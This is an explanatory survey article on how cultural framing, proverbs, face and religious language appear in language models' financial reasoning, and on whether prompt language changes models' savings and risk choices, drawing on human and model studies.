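# Cultural framing and idioms in language models' financial reasoning

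## What is cultural framing in financial reasoning, and how are financial choices tested?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, answer everyday questions about saving, borrowing, investing and giving. Some answers draw on ideas from a particular culture, such as a proverb about thrift or a religious rule against charging interest. Cultural framing means presenting a decision, or reasoning about it, through such ideas while the payoffs stay the same. Researchers study when models do this and whether it changes the option a model picks.

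A man in a Chinese town might ask a model how much cash to give a cousin who is marrying next month. He can afford 600 or 1,000 yuan, and he expects most other relatives to give about 1,000. If the man later marries, the cousin will by custom give him as much as he gave. The man puts the chance that he will marry at one half.

An expected-value argument multiplies each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The extra 400 yuan has an even chance of coming back, so on average it returns 200 and costs the man 200. If only money matters, he should give 600. A Chinese idiom about thrift, "a thin stream flows long", leads to the same answer without arithmetic. Concern for face, meaning a person's standing in others' eyes, leads to giving 1,000, because the relatives will compare the gifts and the smaller one may embarrass both him and the cousin.

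Such comparisons strongly affect some real budgets. Bulte, Wang and colleagues, in *In rural China, gift-giving is an increasingly costly competition*, put gifts at about 10% of income. In the villages they sampled, gift spending grew by 30% a year between 2006 and 2011, while income grew by 20%. Kanbur, Zhang and Chen, in *Peer Effects, Risk Pooling, and Status Seeking*, used households' own records of gifts received in three villages. They found that people's giving largely followed that of their peers and that status was another important motive.

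Some of the cultural details in this example affect the payoffs rather than the framing. Bulte and colleagues also describe gifts as a kind of credit or insurance, because gifts maintain the relationships a family relies on in a bad year. If the man's uncle would refuse him a loan after a small gift, the larger gift has a financial return that the sum above left out. A model that points this out is correcting the payoffs. To isolate framing, a test has to fix the payoffs in the question and vary only the ideas around them.

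The example also shows why researchers need to record the cultural idea a model mentions separately from the option it picks. The idiom and the arithmetic both lead to 600 yuan. A model could discuss face and still recommend 600, or recommend 1,000 without mentioning it. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026), a study that sorted AI-written financial advice by theme, found that insurance advice relied most on religious and cultural framing, and stock advice on technical reasoning. These counts describe the wording of the advice. To learn whether the framing changed the recommendations, researchers need to compare the policies or portfolios that the models recommended.

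### Face

The scholarly definition of face goes back to a 1944 article by Hsien-chin Hu, which *Face and Stereotyped Notions About Chinese Face Behavior* (Ho, 1980) took as the standard source. Hu distinguished two Chinese words. *Mianzi* (*mien-tzu* in the older spelling) is "a reputation achieved through getting on in life, through success and ostentation", and a person can borrow it, compete for it or add to it. *Lian* (*lien*) is "the confidence of society in the integrity of ego's moral character", and someone who loses it can no longer function properly in the community. Ho accepted the distinction but noted that the two words overlap in ordinary speech.

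The wedding gift is a matter of mianzi, which people can raise or damage by spending, giving or refusing. Cheating the cousin out of a debt would put lian at risk. *Connecting Environmental Perception, Awe, Face Consciousness, and Environmentally Responsible Behaviors*, a study of tourists, gives a shorter definition by the scholar Qi that covers both: "the social anchoring of self in the gaze of others".

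The desire to gain face and the fear of losing it can also affect spending differently, and *The Effects of Traditional Concepts on Personal Values Among University Students* treats them as separate motives. For example, a man who fears losing face gives the usual 1,000 yuan, while one who wants to gain it might give 1,500.

Ho wrote his article largely to dispute the idea that face overrides everything else for Chinese people. He concluded only that Chinese people are more conscious of face than others are, partly because their language has so many expressions for it. He also objected to using face to explain everything, which he compared to saying that a schoolboy skips his homework because he is lazy. The same objection can apply to a language model that brings up face whenever a user has a Chinese name, since it may be repeating the stereotype Ho described regardless of the user's situation.

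### How culture can enter an answer

Culture can reach a model's answer by at least five routes, and a study can vary each of them.

- Prompt language is the language of the question. The man could ask about the gift in Chinese or in English. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025), which tested whether six models would accept money in return for an inconvenience, found that switching the prompt from English to another language changed the answers far more than its other changes to the prompt. The model's reasoning language can differ from the prompt language, so a careful study reports both.

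- A cultural cue is a detail that signals the user's background, such as a name, a place or a religion. The man might mention that the wedding is in Guizhou, or that the family is Muslim.

- A role-play prompt is an instruction to answer as a person of a stated country, age or background. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, told two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-mini, to play a survey respondent of a given age, gender, city, education and monthly income. Role-play differs from a cue in its purpose. With a cue the model learns whom it is advising, and with role-play it learns whom to imitate. A good imitation of a reckless investor would be bad advice.

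- A researcher can also place an idiom in the prompt, for instance by adding the line about the thin stream to the man's question. His circumstances and the amounts stay as they were. Proverbs suit this purpose because many of them carry a recommendation, which is why Lejarraga (2026), in *Proverbs As A Window On Collective Prescriptions*, could use them as evidence of what communities prescribe.

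- Model origin is the country in which the model's developer is based. It can matter through the text on which the developer trained the model and through later tuning, the further training that shapes how the model responds.

Model origin is the hardest of these to interpret. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) compared models' answers with those of survey respondents in Egypt and the United States, and examined the effect of the training text's language mix separately from that of prompt language. Later tuning can also change a model's choices, even when it has no cultural content. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tuned a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, towards two attitudes to risk, one close to neutral and one more cautious, and its choices closely matched the targets. So when a study such as *Artificial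 Finance* (2025) puts the same financial questions to five GPT models, DeepSeek and Gemini, any gap between the Chinese model and the American ones might reflect national culture or one company's tuning decisions.

Ordinary questions mix the routes. Someone who writes in Chinese, gives a Chinese name and asks about red envelopes (the usual wrapping for gifts of cash) has combined prompt language with two cultural cues. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) shows how to pull such influences apart. It put survey questions to models in English and in simplified Chinese, and in each language it combined them with an American identity, a Chinese identity or none. That gives six conditions, enough to tell an effect of language from an effect of the stated country. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, a label for the populations that psychologists have studied most.)

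Earlier work often used region or language as a proxy for culture. Of the 90 papers that *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024) surveyed, 37 used region, 35 used language and 17 used both. If a model makes more patient choices in Chinese than in English, that shows a difference between languages, and attributing it to Chinese culture requires further argument.

### The standard choice tasks

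Economists study financial choices using small tasks with stated amounts, because real choices such as wedding gifts are hard to compare across countries with different prices and customs. Researchers have also used these tasks to test language models.

In a lottery choice, a person chooses between a gamble and a sure amount, such as an even chance of 100 or nothing versus a sure 40. A researcher can repeat the question with different sure amounts to find the one the person values as much as the gamble. A person who prefers a sure amount to a gamble with a higher average payoff is risk averse.

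To turn such choices into one number, many researchers assume constant relative risk aversion. The value, or utility, of receiving an amount x is then

u(x) = x^(1−r) / (1−r)

where r measures risk aversion. At r = 0 only the average payoff counts, a positive r means risk aversion and a negative r means a taste for risk. Take r = 0.5, which makes u(x) twice the square root of x. Winning 100 has a utility of 20 and winning nothing has a utility of 0, so the even gamble has an average utility of 10. A sure 25 also has a utility of 10, which makes the gamble worth exactly 25 to this person. A sure 40 has a utility of about 12.6. The person therefore takes the 40, although the gamble pays 50 on average.

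The word "relative" means that the choice stays the same if every amount in the question grows a hundredfold. The formula does not work at r = 1, where economists use the logarithm of x instead. A person with an r of 1 or more would refuse any gamble with some chance of winning nothing, however large the prize.

Song and colleagues applied this formula to survey data from real people in four cities. They estimated an average r of 0.13 in Nanjing, 0.31 in Dhaka, 0.42 in Sydney and 0.765 in Hong Kong. One of the Sydney questions offered a choice between a sure 8 and an even chance of 20 or 0.5. By the formula, that gamble is worth about 9.4 to someone with the Nanjing average and about 7.3 to someone with the Sydney average, so only the first would gamble. These estimates are weak evidence about national character because the Dhaka respondents were all taxi drivers, the Sydney sample had only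 64 people, and the lotteries differed between surveys.

A sooner-or-later task offers a smaller reward now or a larger one after a delay. The usual formula gives a reward x that arrives after t years a present value of

x / (1+d)^t

where d is the yearly discount rate, and a higher rate means less patience. Suppose the choice is 100 euros today or 107.50 in a year. At d = 0.10 the later payment is worth 97.73 today, so the person takes the 100. At d = 0.05 it is worth 102.38, and the person waits. The two options are equal at a rate of 7.5%.

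Psychologists often prefer a different curve, A/(1+kD), in which a reward A loses value quickly over the first days of a delay D and more slowly after that. The k in this formula and the d in the other are not interchangeable, so the "discount rates" reported by two studies may not be directly comparable.

Two other tasks concern sharing. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum, say 100, and the other has to accept the split. Since the divider gains nothing by giving, any gift shows some concern for the other player or for how the divider will look. In the ultimatum game, the other player can refuse, and then both get nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept an offer of 1 out of 100. A player might refuse it because the offer is unfair or because accepting it would mean a loss of face, and the refusal alone is not enough to tell which.

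The form of the answer also matters when testing models. Song and colleagues told their models to name an option without explaining it, ran every question three times and kept the majority answer. Buchanan and Foster required a single letter and asked each question again with the options swapped. The swap mattered because six of the seven open models they tested favoured the first option even when both options were identical. Designs like these give clear choices but no stated reasons to examine, while asking for advice in prose produces many reasons but often no choice that a researcher can score.

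### How much people differ

To judge whether a model answers like people from a particular country, researchers need a human baseline, meaning answers to the same task from a described sample of people. The broadest baseline comes from *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018). Its Global Preference Survey, part of the 2012 Gallup World Poll, covered representative samples totaling 80,000 people in 76 countries. Interviewers asked lottery questions and sooner-or-later questions in sequences of five, which narrowed down the point where a respondent had no preference between the options. The researchers scaled the amounts to each country's median household income.

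Patience differed by a statistically significant amount in 83% of country pairs, and willingness to take risks did in 78%. The ten most patient countries were all in Western Europe or the English-speaking world, and the ten most willing to take risks were all in Africa or the Middle East.

Preferences varied far more within countries than between them. Country accounted for 13.5% of the variation between individuals in patience, 9.0% in risk taking, and about 10% on average across the survey's six traits. Some of the remaining variation is measurement error, since people do not always answer such questions the same way twice. Falk and colleagues calculated that under a very pessimistic assumption about this error, the country shares would be about three times as high, and they were confident that the true figure does not exceed 50%. Either way, country is a weak guide to a person's choices.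 A model that gave every Japanese user the same cautious answer would be wrong about many of them, even if it had the national average right.

The averages depend on the sample and the task. Yamamoto, McDonald and Read (2025), in *Does cross-modal discounting generalize to non-WEIRD cultures?*, asked people on online work platforms to choose between a month's income today and twice as much in a year. They found that 68.6% of the Japanese participants chose to wait, compared with 41.8% of the Americans. This fits the common image of Japanese people as patient, but is hard to reconcile with the Global Preference Survey, in which no East Asian country made the top ten for patience and the group of the United States, Canada and Australia scored higher than any other group. A model could match one of these baselines but not the other.

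Differences in financial behavior between countries may have causes other than culture. Household saving has been about 20% of GDP in China and under 5% in the United States, and the proposed causes include weak public insurance, habit and even grammar. In *Knowing When to Splurge*, Manger and Matthews (2021) tried to isolate culture by studying people who live under the same institutions. They recruited 1,214 Canadians, about two thirds of them of Chinese descent, to play a saving game. Players earned an income for 18 rounds and nothing for the last 6, faced unpredictable expenses throughout, and improved their chance of winning a gift card by spending evenly. Some players had compulsory insurance against large expenses.

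Insurance cut savings by about 6 units, more than a fifth of the average. Chinese ethnicity made a difference of a quarter of a unit, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and growing up in a Chinese-speaking household made no larger difference. The only hint of a cultural effect was that insurance reduced saving less among people from Chinese-speaking homes, which Manger and Matthews considered suggestive at best.

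The experiment counts against the idea that Chinese people have a general habit of thrift wherever they live. It is weaker evidence about thrift in China, because migrants and their descendants may differ from those who stayed, and most of the participants chose to play in English. The game also left out family influences on saving. Participants could not save for a child, because money left at the end was worthless, and no relatives were there to see what they spent.

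## Do models bring up proverbs, face and faith when they reason about money?

### What proverbs recommend

Many languages have proverbs about thrift, so a model that recommends saving can usually cite one in support. How much support the proverb adds depends on what proverbs as a whole recommend. Lejarraga and two colleagues studied 49,528 proverbs from seven English-language collections, five of them American or British and two covering proverbs from around the world.

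The researchers gave each proverb, along with a short machine-written explanation of its meaning, to Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. Gemma judged whether the proverb offers guidance on how to act and rated it on nine five-point scales, including one from "strongly favoring caution" to "strongly favoring risk". Two trained human assistants rated 500 randomly chosen proverbs in the same way. Across the nine scales, Gemma's average ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.74, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and the two assistants' averages correlated with each other at 0.84.

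Gemma classed about two thirds of the proverbs as guidance, and the assistants nearly three quarters. Proverbs about preparation and prudence usually give advice, while those about fate and death mostly describe how life is. On average, the guidance favors caution over risk and the long term over the short term. The preference for the long term was the clearest result. The guidance also favors honesty and kindness, and leans towards suspicion rather than trust.

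On other topics, proverbs contradict each other. The sharpest split was over whether to go one's own way or do what others expect (autonomy versus compliance), which scored about 0.65 on a measure where 0 means all the advice points the same way and 1 means an even split. Advice about cooperation and competition, equality and hierarchy, and one's own interests and those of others also averaged close to neutral, because opposing proverbs cancelled out. Even the overall direction was uncertain for the last of these, since the assistants' judgements showed a lean towards self-interest, while Gemma's showed no lean or a slight one the other way.

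A wedding gift raises these contested questions. The man choosing between 600 and 1,000 yuan has to decide how far to follow his relatives' expectations and how much weight to give the cousin's interests. The Chinese saying "courtesy calls for a return" supports the larger gift, and "the gift is light but the feeling is heavy" supports the smaller one. Proverbs about risk clearly lean towards caution, but someone who wants to buy a volatile stock can still cite "Fortune favors the bold", just as someone who wants to avoid it can cite "Look before you leap". Because a speaker can pick a proverb to justify either option, a proverb in a model's answer is weak evidence of why the model chose as it did.

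The results also make it harder to claim that a proverb reflects a particular culture. English proverbs favor patience too, so a model that quotes a saying about patience when answering in Chinese may not be drawing on a Chinese tradition of thrift. The main patterns were similar in all seven collections. However, the collections do not divide cleanly by culture, and the researchers counted every proverb once, however rarely people use it. Earlier comparisons of different countries' proverbs were small, and Lejarraga and his colleagues leave a large one to future work.

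### Do models understand proverbs?

Early tests cast doubt on whether models could interpret proverbs at all. Liu, Koto and colleagues (2023), in *Are Multilingual LLMs Culturally-Diverse Reasoners?*, collected 2,313 proverbs in English, German, Russian, Bengali, Mandarin Chinese and Indonesian, and placed each in a short conversation. In one, a person asks for help with a project, and a friend agrees but adds that it is better to teach someone to fish than to give them a fish. The model had to choose whether the friend wants to teach the person how to do the project or would rather just help with it.

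The researchers tested memory separately by deleting the last word of each proverb and checking whether the model could supply it. They used open models of the time, including Meta's LLaMA-2 and the multilingual mT0. The models had memorized more proverbs in English and Chinese than in the other languages. In English, they were better at interpreting the proverbs they had memorized, but in Chinese this advantage was inconsistent.

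Figurative proverbs, whose meaning differs from the literal words, were harder for models in some languages. The largest version of mT0 interpreted 88% of literal Russian proverbs correctly and 77% of figurative ones. In Chinese it did slightly better on the figurative ones. The researchers also asked which reading the speaker did *not* mean. With only two readings to choose from, anyone who understands the proverb can answer both questions, but most of the models that had done well on the original question did badly on the reversed one. Their original scores probably overstated their understanding.

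Liu and colleagues also translated the Chinese conversations into English, corrected the translation by hand and replaced the Chinese names with English ones. If language were the only obstacle, a model should then do as well on these translations as it did in whichever original language it handled better. mT0 fell short by 5.7 percentage points and a mid-sized LLaMA-2 by 19.4. The researchers called this shortfall a "culture gap".

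Later models did much better. In *BRoverbs* (2025), a multiple-choice test of Brazilian proverbs in Portuguese, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored about 97%. *MasalBench* (2026) found that multilingual models also did well at understanding Persian proverbs in context, although Persian has far less training text than English.

In *Beyond Understanding* (2025), models were worse at using Egyptian Arabic idioms appropriately than at understanding them. Average accuracy was about 14 percentage points lower for use, where the best result was 85%. The models also scored lower on understanding these idioms than on understanding proverbs in standard Arabic, and scored highest on English proverbs.

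Current models are newer than the ones in these tests, so if one gives financial advice in a major language without quoting a proverb, it's probably not because it would misunderstand one.

### Religious framing in financial emails

Religion is the one cultural theme that researchers have counted directly in financial advice written by models. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok by asking for short emails in which a financial adviser tells a client why life insurance matters. Other prompts concerned global stocks and buying a house. The prompts described the adviser and the client each as Christian, Muslim, Hindu or of no stated religion, which made 16 pairings.

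Three researchers each ran all 48 prompts on all three models, producing 432 emails. Two ran them around May 2025, one in the United States and one in Japan, and the third ran them in the United States about a month later. They used private browser windows or, for Gemini, turned off saved activity so that earlier prompts would not affect later ones.

The researchers then sorted the emails into three groups. Emails with explicit religious framing quoted scripture or used terms such as "halal", "stewardship" or "dharma". Those with implicit framing used milder language with religious overtones, such as "growing blessings", "values" or "beliefs". The rest had no religious framing. The coders also recorded whether an email invoked the adviser's religion, the client's or a shared one. They settled their disagreements in a meeting.

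| Model | No religious framing | Implicit | Explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 15% | 12% | 73% |
| Gemini | 13% | 4% | 83% |
| Grok | 18% | 10% | 72% |

The models used religious framing only when the prompt named a religion, and only about one in ten emails written from such prompts left religion out. By type of decision, the share of all emails without religious framing ranged from about 12.5% for life insurance to 18% for stocks. These shares are low because 15 of the 16 pairings named at least one religion in the prompt. The 27 emails from prompts that named no religion make up roughly two fifths of all the emails without religious framing.

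Some of the coded words are ambiguous, since a secular adviser might also write about "stewardship" or a client's "values". It is somewhat reassuring that the coders found nothing religious in the neutral emails. But they had to record whether the adviser and client shared a religion, so they knew which religions each prompt named, and this could have affected how they read ambiguous words.

Some emails explicitly framed financial decisions in religious terms. In one between two Muslims about life insurance, ChatGPT wrote that "planning for the future is part of fulfilling our duty" to family and community. In another, between two Hindus about buying a house, it wrote that the purchase "aligns with the Grihastha stage of life", the householder stage in Hindu tradition. Gemini kept to finance in a neutral email about stocks, writing that "diversifying internationally can help mitigate country-specific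 risk." Across the full set, the researchers counted 90 emails with a religious greeting and 58 that quoted or referred to scripture.

When adviser and client shared a religion, the emails explicitly invoked it in 24 of 27 combinations of religion, decision and model. When a religious adviser wrote to a client whose religion was not stated, the adviser's faith still shaped the email in 21 of 27 combinations. The researchers object that this treats the client as a fellow believer without evidence.

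However, the prompt's wording may explain some of this. It specifies an email by, say, a Hindu financial adviser and gives no other detail about that person, so a human writer might reasonably assume that the religion was meant to matter. The study therefore shows how readily models build on a religious identity that the prompt makes prominent. It is weaker evidence of how they respond to a user who mentions a mosque in passing while asking about a mortgage.

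Differences between the models were small. The researchers scored each email 0 for no religious framing, 1 for implicit and 2 for explicit. Gemini's emails averaged 0.16 points higher than Grok's, while ChatGPT and Grok did not differ significantly. The emails from a month later scored about 0.15 points lower than the first set, but the statistical evidence for that drop was weak. Running the prompts in Japan rather than the United States made no significant difference.

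The type of decision affected the amount of religious language less than it affected the emails' other content. In most of the statistical models, religious framing did not differ significantly between stocks, houses and insurance. The researchers also sorted the emails by theme, using ChatGPT to help assign codes, which they then reviewed. Religious framing appeared 38 times in the stock emails and 43 times in the insurance emails. Technical financial reasoning fell from 47 instances for stocks to 11 for insurance, while culture-specific terms rose from 15 to 36.

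These results all concern wording. The researchers state that they did not study whether the substance of the advice changed, and their prompts left little room for it to change. Every prompt asked for an email about the importance of a purchase, so every email had to argue for buying. A test of recommendations would need to let the model advise against the insurance or suggest a smaller policy.

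But religious wording can also change the advice itself. In a stock email to a Muslim client, Grok wrote that "Sharia-compliant investment options may bring peace of mind". Such options exclude some companies and interest-bearing products, so following the suggestion may lead to a different portfolio. The researchers warn that such advice can leave out conventional investments that some Muslim clients would want. How often religious language appears does not show whether the advice suits the client.

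### Cultural reasons outside finance

Evidence about other cultural reasons comes mostly from questions that aren't about money. *CCD-Bench* (Rahman and Salam, 2026) gave 17 models 2,182 dilemmas about family, work, education, wellness, science, the arts and lifestyle. OpenAI's o3 model wrote ten possible answers to each dilemma, each reflecting the values of a different group of countries, such as Nordic Europe or Confucian Asia. The answers did not name the countries. Rahman and Salam asked each model to pick an answer and explain its choice, and invited it to refer to nine cultural dimensions from GLOBE, a study of values in 62 societies.

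The table gives the four dimensions that the models cited most and the two they cited least, averaged over the 17 models.

| Dimension | What it covers | Share of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| In-group collectivism | Loyalty to family and organization | 38.2% |
| Performance orientation | Rewarding improvement and excellence | 37.1% |
| Future orientation | Planning, investing and delaying gratification | 35.0% |
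| Institutional collectivism | Sharing resources and acting together | 33.5% |
| Gender egalitarianism | Reducing differences in gender roles | 5.7% |
| Assertiveness | Dominance and confrontation | 5.2% |

Rahman and Salam compare these rates with a chance level of 11%, or one in nine, which assumes that each explanation cited one dimension. But 87.9% cited two or more, so random citation would produce a rate of at least 21%. The top four rates are still well above that.

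Of the nine dimensions, in-group collectivism is closest to family duty and future orientation is closest to thrift. So models readily gave these kinds of reasons for everyday decisions, at least in English and when the instructions offered them. Face is not one of the nine, so the test did not measure how often models would have appealed to it. The rates varied by model. GPT-4.1, for example, cited in-group collectivism in 54.7% of its explanations.

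The models' choices fit these explanations poorly. Every model picked the Nordic answer most often, at an average of 20.2%, or twice the chance rate. The answers for the Middle East and North Africa, which stress hierarchy and loyalty to the group, were among the least chosen, at 5.8%. A model can evidently cite loyalty to family while choosing an option written for a more individualist society. This is one reason to test separately whether stated reasons drive choices.

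*CCD-Bench* left out specialized reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) examined how one of these, a Chinese model from January 2025 called DeepSeek-R1, reasons in several languages. The researchers wrote four questions about the race to lead in AI, the Second World War in Asia, internet regulation and how to seek the blessing of one's elders. None of the four is about money. Some of the study's ethical dilemmas have a financial side, such as whether a country should share a valuable technology or profit from it, but they are not about saving, spending or investing.

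The question about elders comes closest to household customs. Asked in English, R1 described Hindu, East Asian, Islamic and Western practices. Asked in Chinese, it described only Chinese ones and suggested bringing tea or traditional snacks, adding that the gift "does not have to be expensive". Asked in Hindi, it described Indian customs such as touching the elders' feet. R1 reasoned about the Hindi question in English, but that reasoning already referred to Indian traditions. The culture in the answers varied with the prompt language rather than the reasoning language.

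R1 also brought up China when the question gave no reason to. One dilemma was whether the richer of two fictional countries, Auroria and Gondoria, should share its clean energy technology. When asked in Chinese, R1 began with China's commitment to international cooperation before it turned to Auroria. In English, it reasoned about climate change and past conflict between the two countries and did not mention China. The researchers found these differences by reading the answers, so the examples don't show how often such differences occur.

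Cultural references in R1's reasoning would also be hard to count because the length of that reasoning depends on the language. On a set of questions about cultural values, R1 usually reasoned for 500 to 700 tokens (the word fragments that models process) in English, but often wrote no reasoning in Chinese. A researcher who searched only the reasoning for Chinese idioms would often have nothing to search, even when the answer mentioned many Chinese customs.

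*Evaluating Cultural and Linguistic Alignment Across the LLMs* compared GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen on scenarios that involved identity, language and facework, which means protecting one's own and others' face in conversation. The American models, GPT-4 and Claude, emphasized individualism and directness. The Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen, put more weight on the group and communicated less directly. GPT-4 also changed its style when prompted in Chinese.

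This comparison suggests that both model origin and prompt language can affect how a model handles face. It concerns communication style, though, which can change without affecting a financial decision. If a user asks how to respond to a friend who wants a loan, one model might suggest a plain refusal and another might suggest blaming a tight month to spare the friend embarrassment, but both replies refuse the loan.

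When a prompt does ask for a cultural perspective, the result can be a single stock phrase. In *Metaphors We Compute By*, Chang, Qu and Li (2026) asked Gemini 3 Flash for metaphors about time, death, success, family and freedom. Each prompt told the model to avoid clichés and named either one country (the United States, Japan, China, India or Brazil) or none. They collected 600 metaphors, all in English, from 20 attempts at each combination.

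Of the 20 metaphors for death in India, 17 described a clay pot that breaks and lets the air inside rejoin the sky, an image from Hindu philosophy. The vast majority of the metaphors for death in China used an old idiom about a fallen leaf returning to its roots. Other combinations were more varied. The metaphors for success in India, for example, drew on stepwells, handwoven cloth and musical training. When the prompt named no country, the metaphors were often poetic but had no clear tie to any one culture, although those for time and death were closer to the American metaphors than to the Indian or Brazilian ones.

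None of the five topics was money. But if asking for a Chinese view of saving had the same effect, a model might repeat one thrift proverb in many answers. A count would show that the proverb is common, but the model might be adding it to advice it would have given anyway.

### How common are idioms and appeals to face in financial answers?

No published study appears to have counted how often models use idioms or appeal to face when they reason about money. The standard choice tasks provide little evidence about this. *Artificial Finance* compared seven models with people in 53 countries, using the median of 100 answers to each question, and found little evidence of cultural influence on the models' choices. That result doesn't show what reasons a model would give a user who asked for advice.

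Some larger tests include realistic conversations about money. *CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models in 14,610 simulated conversations set in ten parts of East and Southeast Asia, in English and local languages. Money is one of its seven subject areas. One model plays a user who reveals the situation gradually, and a second gives advice. A third judges the advice using a list of relevant customs and taboos that the advising model is not given.

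In one conversation, a Malaysian Chinese father is negotiating with a hotel over his child's wedding. He wants a quiet space for a morning tea ceremony, and the manager keeps hinting at extra fees. Later he asks how to bring up the fire risk of burning incense with both the manager and the family's elders. The judge scores the advice for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but does not record how often the adviser appeals to face. Counting the word "face" would not be enough to measure this, because good advice on talking to the elders could protect everyone's face without using the word.

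## Does the language of the question change the financial choice?

A model should choose the same option whatever language a financial question is asked in, as long as the amounts and dates stay the same. Research on this often starts from the claim that a language's grammar affects how much its speakers save.

### The linguistic-savings hypothesis

German speakers can predict rain in the present tense ("Es regnet morgen", literally "it rains tomorrow"), while English speakers have to say that it *will* rain. Mandarin has no tenses. In *The Effect of Language on Economic Behavior*, the economist Keith Chen (2011; journal version 2013) divided languages into those that require speakers to mark the future in predictions, such as English, French and Spanish, and those that do not, such as German, Finnish and Mandarin. These are usually called strong-future and weak-future languages. Chen proposed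 that speakers of weak-future languages save more, an idea economists now call the linguistic-savings hypothesis.

Two mechanisms could produce such an effect. Speakers who always mark the future as separate from the present may feel that it is further away, and people value distant rewards less. They may also think about dates more precisely. As the delay grows, a reward loses value quickly at first and then more slowly, so someone who vaguely expects a payment in 5 to 15 months will value it slightly more, on average, than someone who expects it in exactly 10.

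Chen tested the idea on survey data from 79 countries. Among people of the same age group and sex, speakers of strong-future languages had 54% lower odds of having saved that year. The gap narrowed to about 30% when Chen compared people who also lived in the same country and had similar incomes, education and families. In a separate survey of retired Europeans, households that spoke weak-future languages had about €170,000 more in assets.

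He also checked whether a culture of thrift could explain the link between grammar and saving. People who considered thrift an important value to teach children did save more, but this attitude was almost unrelated to the grammar of their language. Falk and colleagues later found that speakers of weak-future languages were also more patient in the Global Preference Survey.

The main objection is that related languages share both grammar and history. German, Dutch and Swedish all have weak future marking, but they inherited much of their grammar from a common ancestor and their speakers have long been neighbors, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence. When Roberts, Winters and Chen himself took such relationships into account in *Future Tense and Economic Decisions* (2015), the association with saving became much weaker but did not disappear.

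### Experiments on people

The best support for an effect of language comes from an experiment with bilinguals. In *Languages and future-oriented economic behavior*, Ayres, Kricheli Katz and Regev (2023) recruited people who spoke both a strong-future and a weak-future language, and randomly assigned the language of the questions. The 565 participants in the final sample chose between $3 today and a larger amount, up to $7, in a week. Those who answered in the strong-future language wanted about 50 cents more to wait.

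This is the closest human parallel to changing a model's prompt language. It shows that the language of a question can matter, but not that grammar is the reason. As Ayres and colleagues acknowledge, a language may also remind people of beliefs about time that they associate with it.

Mandarin allows a more direct test of grammar's effect, because speakers can include or omit a word for "will" (*jiāng*) without changing the meaning. In *The Effect of Language on Economic Behavior*, Josie Chen, He and Riyanto gave 314 students in Singapore and Taiwan choices between 100 tokens and a larger, later reward. One group saw and heard *jiāng* 72 times, and the other never did.

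The marker had no significant effect on patience in either place. If anything, the students who saw it were slightly more willing to wait. Josie Chen and colleagues point out that they tested only an immediate effect, while the original hypothesis concerns habits that people may develop over many years.

Hungarian speakers can use either the present or the future tense for future events. In *Endogenous language use and patience*, Keller, Kiss and Szakál (2024) asked nearly 3,500 students to build sentences about the coming weekend, the summer and ten years from now. The students also chose between 10,000 forints at once and a larger sum in two weeks. About a quarter of them used the present tense for the weekend, and about 15% did for ten years ahead. The researchers found no consistent link between patience and choice of tense, and some of the correlations in their largest sample were the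 opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

Robertson, Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Language and economic behaviour*, found that English speakers who used the future tense more often were *more* patient. They suggest that "will" conveys certainty instead of distance. A person who says "I will get the money" sounds surer than one who says "I might", and people are more willing to wait for a reward they feel sure of. They also count at least eight experiments in which changing the tense of the options made no significant difference.

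Studies that compare speakers of different languages also conflict. Josie Chen and colleagues cite as opposing evidence a comparison of native speakers of Chinese, German, Danish, Spanish and English, which found that people were more willing to wait when their language marked the future more strongly.

Some of the favorable results also depend on poorly chosen statistical controls. Controlling for education, for example, can create a false association between language and patience, because both might influence a person's education. Three papers that supported the hypothesis, one on personal patience and two on companies, used controls that increased bias. Only one of these papers has a published reanalysis, in which correcting the controls made the effects smaller and no longer statistically significant.

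There is some association between grammar and saving, but little evidence that the future tense itself makes people impatient. A model trained on human writing could reproduce the association, whatever its cause.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 22 languages

Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, tested this on the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced. The models chose between 1,000 tokens in one month and a larger number later. Using tokens avoided differences between currencies. The later reward came one month to three years after the first, and the extra tokens amounted to yearly interest of 5% to 200%.

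GPT itself translated the prompts from English into the other languages. Ten of the 22 languages were weak-future. Goli and Singh swapped the order of the options in half of the trials. They also began each conversation with a ready-made reply in which the model agreed to take part, to make refusals less likely.

GPT-3.5 was 2.8 percentage points less likely to choose the later reward in strong-future languages than in weak-future ones. It chose the later reward 22% of the time, and the interest rate made almost no difference. No discount rate can describe such choices, since anyone, however patient, would be more tempted to wait by 200% interest than by 5%.

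GPT-4 chose the later reward only 16% of the time, but it did respond to the interest rate. Goli and Singh estimated its yearly discount rate, δ, using the standard present-value formula and allowing for some randomness in the choices. In a second version of the test, GPT-4 had to think step by step and explain its decision. The table gives the 95% confidence intervals for δ.

| GPT-4 test | Weak-future languages | Strong-future languages |
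|---|---|---|
| Choice only | 1.715 to 1.948 | 1.948 to 2.210 |
| With explanation | 1.206 to 1.367 | 1.301 to 1.470 |

GPT-4 was more patient in weak-future languages in both versions, as the hypothesis predicts, but the two intervals overlap in the version with explanations. The intervals come from pooling all the answers in each group, so they probably understate how much the result depends on which languages were included.

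Suppose GPT-4 can have 1,000 tokens in a month or a larger reward a year after that. Waiting is worthwhile only if the larger reward is at least 1,000 × (1+δ). Using the middle of each interval, this is about 2,830 tokens in a weak-future language and 3,080 in a strong-future one. Goli and Singh offered seven amounts for this delay, from 1,050 to 3,000 tokens. Apart from random variation, the formula predicts that the language changes the choice only when the offer is 3,000.

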